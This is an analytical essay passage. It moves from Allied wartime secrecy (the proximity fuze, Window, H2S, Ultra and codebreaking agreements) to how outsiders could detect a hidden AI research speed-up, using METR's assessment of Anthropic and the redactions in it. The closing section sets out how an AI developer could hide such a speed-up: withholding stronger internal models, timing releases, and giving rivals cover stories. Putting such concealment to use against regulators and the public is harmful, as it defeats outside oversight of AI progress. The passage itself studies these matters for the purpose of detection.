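His secrecy may have distorted the debate about the ban. The jammer meant that the fuze might lose its value soon after the Germans understood it, which was a reason to save it for an important occasion. But the jammer could also protect Allied bombers against German copies, which weakened the airmen's main objection to releasing the fuze. If the Combined Chiefs did not know about the jammer, they could not consider either point. The Navy's post-war report confirms the weakness, describing all the army's fuzes as relatively vulnerable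 to countermeasures, although no enemy had yet used any.

WW2DB also says that the Germans captured an ammunition dump with 20,000 proximity fuzes during the Ardennes offensive, and that the Americans quickly built 200 jammers and installed them in bombers in England. *Shells hunt targets by radio*, a magazine article written soon after the war, describes the Germans overrunning a dump that held thousands of shells, but says the Americans recovered it intact and the Germans took none. The figure of 20,000 would be nearly a tenth of all the proximity-fuzed ammunition on the Continent, so it needs better evidence than a website.

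WW2DB explains that German engineers did not recognise what they had because they believed no radio could survive being fired from a gun. This is only partly convincing. Germany had worked on more than thirty kinds of proximity fuze, and by the end of the war it was producing a radio fuze for rockets. An engineer from that programme would surely have understood a captured American fuze, so it is more likely that the shells never reached such an engineer. German commanders did realise they were facing something new, since an American intelligence report said they were offering a reward for an intact fuze. NavWeaps says the Germans eventually recovered some duds but could not copy them before the war ended.

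The Soviet Union obtained a fuze through espionage, which the ban on firing over land could not have prevented. In late December 1944 Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer who inspected military electronics for the army, gave a complete fuze to Alexander Feklisov, a Soviet intelligence officer in New York, who later described the handover in his memoirs. The manufacturers told most of their suppliers nothing important, and marines guarded the trains. Even the letters in the cover name "VT" had no meaning, according to the U.S. Navy's *VT Fuzes for Projectiles and Spin-Stabilized Rockets* (1946), although people often say they stood for "variable time". But by Johns Hopkins APL's estimate, about a million people had some part in developing, making or using the fuze.

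### Two other secrets that could fall from the sky

The British faced a similar decision about Window, strips of metal foil that bombers dropped to blind enemy radar. Each strip was about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so it reflected the signal strongly, and a cloud of strips filled the screen with false echoes. British scientists had shown by 1942 that Window worked, but the Germans could easily copy it once they found a strip on the ground. Fighter Command and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, feared that German bombers would use it against the radar that protected Britain, and they persuaded the government to wait.

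Churchill approved the use of Window in the summer of 1943, by which time Germany had few bombers to send against Britain. On the night of 24 July, 791 British bombers attacked Hamburg using it, and only 12 failed to return. At the loss rate of earlier raids on the city, about 6%, they would have lost nearly 50. The Germans had already invented the same thing, which they called Düppel, and had also kept it secret. Hermann Göring, the head of their air force, had stopped work on it because he was afraid the British would find out.

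The delay in using Window was reasonable while German bombers were a serious threat to Britain. It became harder to defend as British raids grew and German ones shrank, because a device that helped all bombers would help Britain more. The Allies' superiority in bombers was also a reason to keep the fuze from Germany, because the fuze threatened bombers. So the Combined Chiefs could consistently have approved Window in 1943 while still withholding the fuze from use where Germany might recover it.

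The British took the risk much earlier with H2S, a radar that showed a bomber's crew an outline of the ground through cloud or darkness. It depended on the magnetron, whose solid copper body was very hard to destroy with a demolition charge, and the British knew that they would eventually lose a set over Europe. They also needed magnetrons for the aircraft that hunted U-boats, so a capture could have helped Germany in the Atlantic too. They first used H2S over Germany on 30 January 1943, and three days later the Germans recovered a set from the bomber at Rotterdam.

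The Germans used what they learned from the wreck to build receivers that let night fighters home in on H2S, and similar ones that warned U-boats of approaching aircraft. But the U-boats did not get these receivers until the autumn, after they had lost the decisive battles of that spring. German radars based on the captured design reached service only in small numbers near the end of the war. Although the British lost the secret almost immediately, they still had months to benefit from it.

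Germany took about eight months to fit U-boats with a countermeasure to the new radar, and nearly two years to use its own version of the radar in combat. This suggests that a captured fuze would probably have led to a German jammer well before a German copy, especially since Salisbury had needed only two weeks to build a jammer. A jammer would have reduced the Allies' advantage, but a copy could have helped Germany shoot down Allied bombers.

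### Did the ban last too long?

Until late 1943 the ban made very little difference to the armies, because they had almost no fuzes to fire. The first model was too large for most army shells and too difficult to make in the quantities the armies needed. Production for the British and American armies began only in November 1943, and by the end of the year the US Army had 126,000. The main question is therefore whether the Allies should have released the fuze for ground fighting in 1944, during the campaigns in Italy and France.

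The Allies had a strong reason to wait. In the spring of 1944 they were sending huge bomber formations over Germany and preparing to land in Normandy, so a German copy would have been extremely dangerous. Holding the fuze back let the armies build up a stock and use it suddenly on a large scale. Shells with the fuze also sometimes burst early over friendly troops, and they endangered the small aircraft that directed artillery fire.

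But the danger of a German copy was probably smaller than the airmen feared. Tuve's team took about two years to go from the first studies to regular production. A German team with a specimen could have avoided many of the Americans' mistakes, but it would still have had to manufacture the fuze. Manufacturing had given the Americans the most trouble, because tubes that worked when an expert made them by hand failed when they were made on an assembly line. At its peak the American programme used about 2,000 plants. Germany would have had to build something similar under heavy bombing, and its slow progress with the captured radar suggests that a fuze lost in the summer of 1944 would have come too late to do much harm. Withholding the fuze that summer definitely put soldiers at a disadvantage, while the protection it gave airmen was uncertain.

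In June 1944 the Combined Chiefs could not know that the war in Europe would end within a year. Because it might have lasted longer and so many bombers were at risk, keeping the ban through the landings was defensible. It was much less defensible by the autumn, when Germany had less time left to copy the fuze and the Allies therefore stood to lose less by using it. Under Axelrod and Iliev's rule, that kind of change should lower the threshold for use.

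The delay after 25 October is the hardest part to justify. After the Combined Chiefs decided that the risk was acceptable, American infantry fought for more than seven weeks without the new shells. Some of that time was needed to distribute the ammunition and train gunners to use it. But the ban had also held back this preparation, so few artillerymen had seen a demonstration when the Germans attacked. If the fuze did less in the Ardennes than its admirers claimed, one reason was that many of the gunners there had never fired it.

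## Sharing secrets with allies, from the Tizard Mission to the 1943 code-breaking agreement

The American proximity fuze owed much to British research. In September 1940 the Tizard Mission, a small group of officers and scientists, gave Merle Tuve's team a British circuit for the fuze. Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, led the mission, which had come to give the still neutral United States some of Britain's most valuable technical secrets.

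An ally may use a secret in ways its owner cannot, but may also leak it. A small extension of Axelrod and Iliev's model shows how large the benefit of sharing has to be. Suppose a secret brings its owner the same benefit, *B*, every year. If *w* is the yearly discount factor and *P* is the chance that the secret survives each year, the secret is worth *B* / (1 − *wP*). If *w* and *P* are both 0.95 and telling an ally lowers *P* to 0.90, the ally must raise the yearly benefit by 49% to make up for the added risk. If strict rules keep *P* at 0.94, a 10% rise is enough. When a secret is less likely to last, a smaller rise can justify sharing it. If *P* starts at 0.5, a 9% rise makes up for a fall of five percentage points.

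Britain was close to this last case in the summer of 1940, because a German invasion could have made all its secrets worthless at once.

### What Tizard brought

Britain had first tried to bargain. In June 1940 its air attaché's office in Washington offered to let American officers in London examine the British bombsight in exchange for an American one (British Air Attaché's Office, 1940). The attaché told members of Congress that if the British sight was just as good, the United States had no reason to withhold its own. They at first suspected "a new ruse". Secrets are awkward to trade because the other side cannot judge one without seeing it, and then has little reason to give anything in return.

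On 8 July the British ambassador, Lord Lothian, proposed to President Roosevelt a general exchange of technical secrets. HistClo's *World War II British scientific establishment* quotes his suggestion of "a small secret British mission". Britain hoped for American secrets in return but did not make its disclosures conditional on getting them.

Churchill and the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt had opposed the idea at first. Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* says it became "much more palatable" after the fall of France. By then Britain needed American factories more than any particular American secret, and haggling would have taken time. A gift was probably also easier for Roosevelt to accept. WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015) explains that isolationist feeling limited the help he could openly give.

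Tizard's team also brought the cavity magnetron, a copper device that produced powerful radio waves only a few centimetres long. Such short waves need only a small aerial, which made accurate radar practical in aircraft. John Randall and Henry Boot of Birmingham University had demonstrated the device earlier that year. Inventors in France, Russia and Japan had already made cavity magnetrons but had not developed them, according to IEEE AESS's *The History Column* (2019), so Britain's secret was that the idea worked at high power.

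Military Wiki's *Tizard Mission* says the British magnetron was a thousand times as powerful as the best American transmitter. It also says the two sides probed cautiously at the first meetings because neither wanted to give away too much for nothing. The Americans were ahead in some aspects of radar, but they were most enthusiastic about the magnetron. According to a student history, *The Tizard Mission*, scientists from both countries met at Tuxedo Park, New York, on 12 October to plan what became the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

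The laboratory later developed the SCR-584 radar, and American industry made the fuze in quantities that Britain could not have managed. Both were based on technology that Britain had shared, and Britain received the finished equipment, which its guns used against the V-1s.

Imperial College London's *The Tizard Mission* quotes John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, as saying that the magnetron led to the proximity fuze. This is mistaken, because the two were separate gifts and the fuze had no magnetron in it.

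Sharing exposed the fuze to many more people, including Julius Rosenberg, who gave one to the Soviet Union. But the Germans got their first British magnetron from a British bomber that came down at Rotterdam, so Britain lost that secret to them by using it rather than by sharing it.

### The Americans visit Bletchley

Codebreaking was riskier to share, because Britain could lose a source it used every day if an ally was careless. The Americans hesitated too. In June 1940 the US Navy rejected a British proposal to work together on Japanese ciphers, according to Benson's *The Origin of U.S.-British Communications Intelligence Cooperation (1940-41)*. At the end of August General George Strong of the US Army suggested to the British chiefs of staff that the two countries exchange intelligence, including the results of codebreaking. The American admiral at the meeting said nothing about the Navy's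 own work, according to NSA's *The International Agreements* (2021).

The American Army and Navy disagreed about what to share. General Joseph Mauborgne, the Army's chief signal officer, wanted to exchange all technical information but saw no need for a constant exchange of intercepted messages. Commander Laurance Safford, who ran the Navy's codebreaking unit, was willing to exchange messages but not methods. Roosevelt approved the Army's plan on 24 October, about a month after its codebreakers had first solved messages in Purple.

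In January 1941 two Army and two Navy officers, led by Captain Abraham Sinkov, an Army codebreaker, sailed for Britain on the battleship King George V. According to *The First Americans* (Sherman, 2016), they wore civilian clothes and their cover story was that they were Canadians. Accounts differ on whether they brought one or two copies of the Purple machine. The Navy men refused to tell even the American naval attaché in London why they had come, and he threatened them with a court martial.

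The British at first ruled out any discussion of Enigma. Sherman says they changed their minds because the Americans gave them Purple. With Churchill's approval, they told the visitors that they were reading Enigma and explained the bombe. But according to Benson, the Americans could take no notes about Enigma and received no documents on how to solve it, and Sinkov could discuss it with only three named officers. NSA says the visitors could take whatever notes they wanted, but this was probably true only of other subjects.

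The Americans gave the British a working machine but went home without enough information to repeat Britain's success against Enigma. The exchange seems to have favored the British, although Sinkov thought the visit had saved the Americans two years of work on German and Italian systems. The British had good reason to be cautious, since the United States was not at war and they could not control what happened to the secret in Washington.

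Their caution also caused suspicion. Burke (2001) reports that American leaders believed for the rest of the war that Bletchley had deliberately withheld what they needed to attack naval Enigma. But he also blames a mid-1941 decision by the US Navy's own codebreakers, which delayed their adoption of British methods and wasted perhaps six months of a new team's time.

### The naval agreement of 1942

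In August 1941 Commander Alastair Denniston, the head of Bletchley, visited Washington and was disturbed to learn that the US Navy was attacking naval Enigma on its own. He wanted the Americans to concentrate on Japanese ciphers, partly for security and partly to avoid duplicating work. His case became weaker in 1942, when Bletchley could not read the U-boat cipher and U-boats were sinking ships off the American coast. The Navy told the British that it would go ahead with its own work on Enigma. Dayton Codebreakers' *Navy Contract NXs7892* reproduces a notice about the Navy's contract, worth about three million dollars, with the National Cash Register Company for machines to break the four-rotor Enigma.

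The British and US navies reached a settlement, the Holden Agreement, in early October 1942. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in Cryptologic History" Calendar* (2023) dates the signing to 2 October. In the agreement's text, the U.S. Navy's *U. S. Navy Department Agreement with the Admiralty* (1942), the British offered to give up naval codebreaking at Kilindini, in Kenya, though the unit there would still read Japanese messages using solutions from other units. The US Navy also took sole control of the joint unit in Melbourne.

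Britain accepted the American work on U-boat Enigma, and each side promised to support the other. Hinsley recalled that Bletchley and the US Navy divided the keys by date, one taking 4 June and the other 5 June, for example, and swapped solutions over a direct line so that each received all the results.

### Alan Turing and the scrambler

The US Army still had no Enigma decrypts of its own in Washington. A quarrel that began over another secret changed this. In late 1942 the Americans refused to let Alan Turing, who was visiting, see a scrambler at Bell Laboratories. On 2 December Field Marshal Sir John Dill, who represented the British chiefs of staff in Washington, asked General Marshall to lift the ban. Marshall replied that the British treated the US Army much the same way. According to Benson's 1997 history, Dill was "horrified" and promised that Britain would now hide nothing.

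Neither side knew what it had already shared. Marshall's intelligence officers complained that Bletchley was withholding its "high-speed analyses", meaning the bombe. The British answered that several Americans had seen it, and that the US Army had not told Britain until December that it was building its own.

Marshall added to the confusion on 6 January 1943, when he wrote to Dill that the British should not give the Army more of this information because doing so would increase the danger. His own staff were demanding the opposite. In March General Strong's deputy went to London to insist on receiving raw German messages and found the British relying on Marshall's letter, which the deputy had never seen.

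By then Turing had permission to see the scrambler, but the two sides still disagreed about whether the Americans could work on Enigma traffic in the United States. Dill had said Britain would show the Americans everything in England, but might refuse to let them work on its most secret traffic at home. The British thought sending Enigma messages across the Atlantic would endanger the source. The US Army wanted experience and a second centre that could continue if anything interrupted the work in Britain. It had also given Britain Purple two years earlier and felt Britain owed it something comparable.

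In mid-March the War Department was studying what would happen if it cut off all exchange. Bletchley's representative in Washington hinted that Britain might do the same. Lieutenant Colonel Telford Taylor of the Special Branch pointed out that neither country's chiefs of staff would tolerate a break. He advised asking for a "foothold" in Enigma and leaving most of the work to the British, although he wanted the Americans to become independent eventually.

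In late April 1943 Taylor, Alfred McCormack and William Friedman went to Bletchley to study how it worked. Commander Edward Travis, who now ran its military side, came to Washington and signed an agreement with Strong on 17 May. The War Department approved it on 15 June. The agreement is often called BRUSA, although Benson uses that name for a naval communications agreement of January 1944.

### What the agreement required

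The text approved by the U.S. War Department runs to sixteen short clauses and two appendices. The table gives the main terms.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Each side would share everything it knew about intercepting and solving the ciphers of Axis armies, air forces and secret services. Diplomatic and neutral traffic was outside the agreement. |
| Division of labour | The Americans took the main responsibility for Japanese army and air ciphers, and the British for German and Italian ones. |
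| Results | Liaison officers could see all decrypts and exchange whatever they thought necessary between London and Washington. |
| Security | The Americans accepted the existing British rules for Ultra. Both sides would send decrypts only in their most secure ciphers. |
| Secrecy of methods | Neither side could lower the classification of shared technical information without the other's consent. |
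| Warnings | If either learned that someone had broken the other's ciphers, it had to say so without delay. They would try to agree on a response that did not expose the source. |

An appendix settled the dispute over Enigma by giving the Americans results and training while leaving Britain in control of most of the work. An American party would solve keys in Britain using British machines, while Washington would look for new methods of attack. Britain would also supply information for the machines at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking headquarters. Bletchley's director kept the final decision on what went to commanders in the field, and Special Liaison Units would deliver it.

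The clause on warnings was needed because the Germans were reading the main Allied convoy cipher that spring, and the US Army had just recognised that its military attachés' code was insecure. A country that reads enemy messages may learn before its ally does that the ally's ciphers are broken. Without a duty to warn, it might keep quiet to protect its source, even if the ally kept losing ships as a result.

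The agreement took effect slowly. Benson reports that the War Department received its first German military Enigma message on 27 August 1943. By January 1944 about 250 Americans were intercepting and solving Enigma in Britain. The British later even gave the Americans access to a reserved series of decrypts, including messages from the Vatican and the French secret service. But in 1943 the British resumed work on some Soviet ciphers without telling the Americans.

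### The French and the Chinese

France was a partner in this work before the United States was. French intelligence passed Polish findings about Enigma to Britain, and Bletchley supplied the French with German air force decrypts until France fell in June 1940. The French codebreakers, who still knew the secret after the defeat, went into hiding in southern France. Their chief, Gustave Bertrand, promised orally that they would reveal nothing. According to the 1951 study in NSA's files, they apparently kept this promise.

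French units that fought under American command in 1944 and 1945 did not receive Ultra, although they were occasionally given information from it in disguise. The First Tactical Air Force was supposed to have a joint French and American headquarters, and its deputy intelligence chief was French, so the Americans kept all Ultra papers out of the building. Instead, three senior officers went to the neighbouring army group's headquarters each morning for a briefing.

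The French First Army protested for about six months that the army group was underestimating the Germans opposite it. The army group put the Germans at about a quarter of the French army's strength, while the French thought the Germans were four times as strong as they were themselves. The Americans could not show the French their best evidence. The French eventually came to trust the estimates, and the 1951 study concludes that they were not particularly handicapped. However, that was the judgement of the people who had excluded them, and an army that thinks it is heavily outnumbered may attack too cautiously.

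China also asked for signals intelligence under a cooperation agreement with the US Navy, and the senior American in the joint organisation lobbied for it at the highest level in Washington. The codebreaking authorities refused, but set up a unit in Chungking with about 100 Americans and a similar number of Chinese. The Americans trained the Chinese in codebreaking, but the unit received no technical help from other American codebreakers. It solved some simple Japanese codes used on the rivers, but learned little of value from them. The arrangement gave China some training and a visible sign of cooperation without risking the Allies' main secrets.

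### The Soviet Union and John Cairncross

A week after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain began sending Moscow summaries drawn from decrypts. It attributed them to senior German officers passing news through Switzerland. Hinsley gave several reasons why Britain did not send more. At first the British did not know whether the Soviet Union would survive. Later they learned from Enigma that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers, so a detailed report that Moscow repeated by radio might have shown Germany that its own ciphers were broken. The Soviets also wanted British intelligence but gave almost none in return.

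Churchill wanted to take more risks than the officials who protected Ultra did. Working relations were poor. The Soviets allowed a British listening station near Murmansk, then locked up its staff on suspicion of spying. The British sometimes stopped the summaries in response to such treatment, but always resumed them.

The Soviets were meanwhile getting decrypts from John Cairncross, a British official at Bletchley who was secretly working for them. He passed them through the Soviet embassy in London around the time of the battle of Kursk, in July 1943. He did not know about the official summaries, but Hinsley thought the Soviets must have realised from his material that the summaries came from decrypts too. The British did not learn what Cairncross had done until after the war.

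Cairncross therefore defeated the cover story and exposed the source to the danger that the British had tried to avoid. Germany seems not to have found out, but the British could not have relied on that. His decrypts may also have been more useful to Moscow than the summaries, which had the same weakness as the early Boniface reports.

### Why Britain and America could share

British stations could hear German army traffic that American stations mostly could not, while the Americans had more machines and better access to Japanese signals in the Pacific. Neither country could easily replace what the other provided, so the threats of March 1943 led to an agreement instead of a break.

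Even units on the same side did not always share secrets. In Australia, the US Navy's codebreakers in Melbourne refused for most of the war to share their work with Central Bureau, an Allied army and air force unit in Brisbane, though both served General MacArthur. Commander Rudolph Fabian, who ran the Melbourne unit, thought that Central Bureau had nothing to offer and that its poor security made it a "menace". Benson suspects that personal quarrels and competition also played a part. But the British had similar complaints about the Soviets, who gave little back and used ciphers the Germans could read.

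The British and Americans could send each other decrypts safely because Germany had no known success against their best cipher machines. Common rules for using Ultra reduced the risk that one country's generals would use it carelessly and lose it for both. The British had already tried these rules in the field, and the Americans' agreement to follow them made it easier for Bletchley to trust people it did not command.

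Each country also had to know that the other would not pass the secret on. According to the 1951 study, they had agreed since early 1941 that neither would give signals intelligence to a third country on its own initiative. The 1943 agreement has no such clause, although its strict limits on distribution had a similar effect. The study's author recalled that the two countries agreed before using a decrypted Japanese message to warn Moscow of the German invasion.

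## What would reveal a hidden speed-up in AI research

German investigators trying to work out whether the Allies were reading Enigma had little evidence beyond lost tankers and missed convoys. People outside an AI company have a similar problem judging how fast its research is going, because they cannot see its unreleased models or experiments. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, let a few people from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, look at its research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing part of the work.

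### What counts as a speed-up

In an AI research speed-up, AI systems do part of the research, which makes progress in building AI faster. One impressive model does not prove a speed-up, because the company may have worked on that model for longer or spent more on it.

Measuring the pace of research requires a unit of progress. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used growth in "effective compute", though some of its forecasters may have understood the term differently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) defines effective compute as the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods. A method that gets the same result from half the computing power therefore doubles effective compute. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

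Progress can therefore speed up without AI's help because a company adds computers faster than before. Anthropic's safety policy excludes this case. As Cotra summarises it, the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating the research rather than more computing power.

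Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. If growth in training compute supplies between a third and a half of normal progress and continues as before, better methods must arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra gives the same range but widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power and labour matter equally, making labour *L* times as fast speeds up discovery by a factor of only √*L*, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

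Counting code can overstate a speed-up. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a METR note that some of his colleagues dispute, Kwa (2026) calculated that this would make each researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive if researchers had spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else. Allowing for the computing power that research also needs, he put the overall speed-up at about 1.8 times.

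Kwa's estimate for researchers hardly depends on how well code substitutes for their other work, but it does assume that the new code is as useful as the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, which would cut the eightfold rise to about 4.4. AI also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before.

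Even a modest speed-up matters if it lasts. Suppose two companies normally progress at the same pace, one is three months ahead, and that company then doubles its pace. After a year, the rival would need 15 months at the normal pace to reach the leader's current position, and after two years it would need 27. A single better model would have added to the lead only once. If the rival also speeds up, to 1.5 times the normal pace, the lead grows by six months a year instead of twelve. This calculation leaves out Cotra's main worry, that better models could speed up research still further.

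### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude without charge.

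The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. The table gives METR's estimates of the pace since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Multiple of earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for tasks with clear specifications | About 2; it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
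| Growth of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth of the index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth of the index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The last figure fits the conclusion least well. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Many of the tests are also becoming too easy to show differences between the best models.

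METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

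Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. The removed material included estimates of progress in methods, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. According to Cotra, it also included METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. The public therefore has some evidence that progress sped up, but must largely trust METR about the cause.

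Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the redactions hide a stronger case than the published one. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. He may be right, since METR called the redacted evidence its most informative. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

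Anthropic had some control over the assessment as well as the text. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These pressures would tend to make METR gentler with Anthropic, but it is unclear whether that would raise or lower its estimate. Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, while the company was preparing to sell shares to investors who might welcome faster progress.

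### What Anthropic said in public

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that the effect of AI on its progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In its public risk report in August, it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

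METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, yet the public wording placed Anthropic below its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

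Anthropic then changed its position within days. On 2 November it amended its S-1, the registration statement that an American company files before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a new warning that "we may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reports three days later. On 10 November Anthropic amended the S-1 again to state that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on the performance of its existing models. On 9 November it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

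Zinner points out that the statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of Anthropic's research. The policy also allows the company to act on an expectation. But the filing is not an admission that Anthropic had already measured a doubling caused by AI. Cotra went further and concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed the threshold.

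### What outsiders can see

The table lists signs that people could notice without access to a company's internal data. A sign is strong evidence only if it is much more likely with a speed-up than without one, under the odds method applied earlier to the German inquiries.

| Sign | Other explanations | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent releases | Competition, or smaller improvements in each release | Weak |
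| Faster gains on benchmarks | A new type of model, more computing power, or training aimed at the tests | Fairly strong for faster progress, weak for its cause |
| Large purchases of computing power | Growing demand from customers | Weak |
| Slower hiring of researchers | Lack of money or candidates | Weak, since more productive researchers could also be a reason to hire more |
| Fewer published papers | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Weak |
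| Staff saying that AI has made them much faster | Enthusiasm, or a financial interest in the company | Weak unless they give measurements |
| A statement in a securities filing | Lawyers' caution, or a wish to impress investors | Strong for what the company believes, weaker for the size of the effect |

Several of these signs would also appear together at a company that was simply growing fast, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence for a hidden speed-up.

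Benchmark trends are the most informative of the signs that don't rely on the company's word. Epoch AI, a research organisation tracking AI progress, found strong evidence that three of four measures had sped up compared with a steady trend from 2023 onwards. The best fit used one trend for ordinary models and another for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. A new kind of model could therefore account for much of the public acceleration even if AI had done none of the research. Epoch AI adds that several other changes happened over the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

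Public benchmarks also miss unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer holds once unreleased models are included, and the latest of these raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz also quotes a comment by Peter Wildeford that AI companies in general have unreleased models more powerful than those available to the public. A long gap between releases might therefore mean that research had stalled, or that the company was holding back a much better model.

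Spending is easier to see but harder to interpret. Rijo reports that Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. In the third quarter it also had $5.0 billion of computing costs under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. A company might pay extra to run experiments that its AI researchers had proposed. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year, so it also had many more customers to serve. Purchase totals do not show how much computing power goes to customers, experiments or training. An outsider would need that breakdown to rule out computing power as the cause of faster progress.

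Revenue growth can also be a misleading sign of a speed-up. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster even without faster growth at either company.

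Staff can describe their work directly, but they are poor at measuring it. In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put the median gain in their output at fourfold, and by November informal reports put the gain from internal models at about twelvefold. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI, so the error may be smaller at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to disclose the survey question and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic survey, in the company's February risk report, for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

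A securities filing deserves more weight, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. But the first warning appeared among the risk factors, where companies tend to list anything that might go wrong. Anthropic also had a reason to sound confident. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the company's core business plan.

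Well-informed outsiders still underestimated the change. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa had used, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks people should have listened to the insiders already raising the alarm. His criticism is fair about the direction of change, but the insiders' public figures ranged from less than a doubling of research to a twelvefold gain for each researcher. Outsiders could not easily reconcile those figures without the internal data.

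## Could an AI developer or a state use a hidden speed-up as the Allies used Ultra?

The public learned of Anthropic's speed-up because the company let METR examine its research and then warned prospective shareholders. A developer that wanted to hide a speed-up would do neither. Ultra suggests how it might justify this, in five steps:

1. The developer can benefit from the speed-up without showing where the benefit came from.
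2. Rivals will accept another explanation for what they see.
3. Only a few people need to know.
4. Exposure would destroy the advantage.
5. The developer is entitled to keep the secret.

All five were roughly true of Ultra in 1943. An AI company could hide its gains more easily than the Allies could, but the rest of the argument would apply to it much less well.

### Hiding the gains

The Allies benefited from a decrypt only when they acted on it, for example by moving a convoy or sinking a tanker, whereas an AI developer can use its gains to do more research on its own computers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, described how a company could keep its most capable systems for internal use, automate its research with them and pull far ahead while outsiders saw only its older products.

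But a company also has to sell products, and these show what it can do. It could hide a speed-up by releasing models just good enough to keep its usual lead. For example, if doubling its pace had stretched its lead from three months to fifteen, it could release models only three months ahead of its rivals' and hide a year of progress.

Holding back a better model would be expensive. If releasing it would have raised Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion by a tenth, holding it back would have cost the company $1.7 billion in revenue every three months. The company would also need that money to buy computing power for its hidden research. It could probably afford to hold back one model for a few months, but it would need another source of funds to keep a gap of several years between its hidden and released models.

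### Giving rivals another explanation

A company has many possible cover stories for a hidden speed-up. It can credit its progress to more chips, better data or a new type of model, and often this will be partly true.

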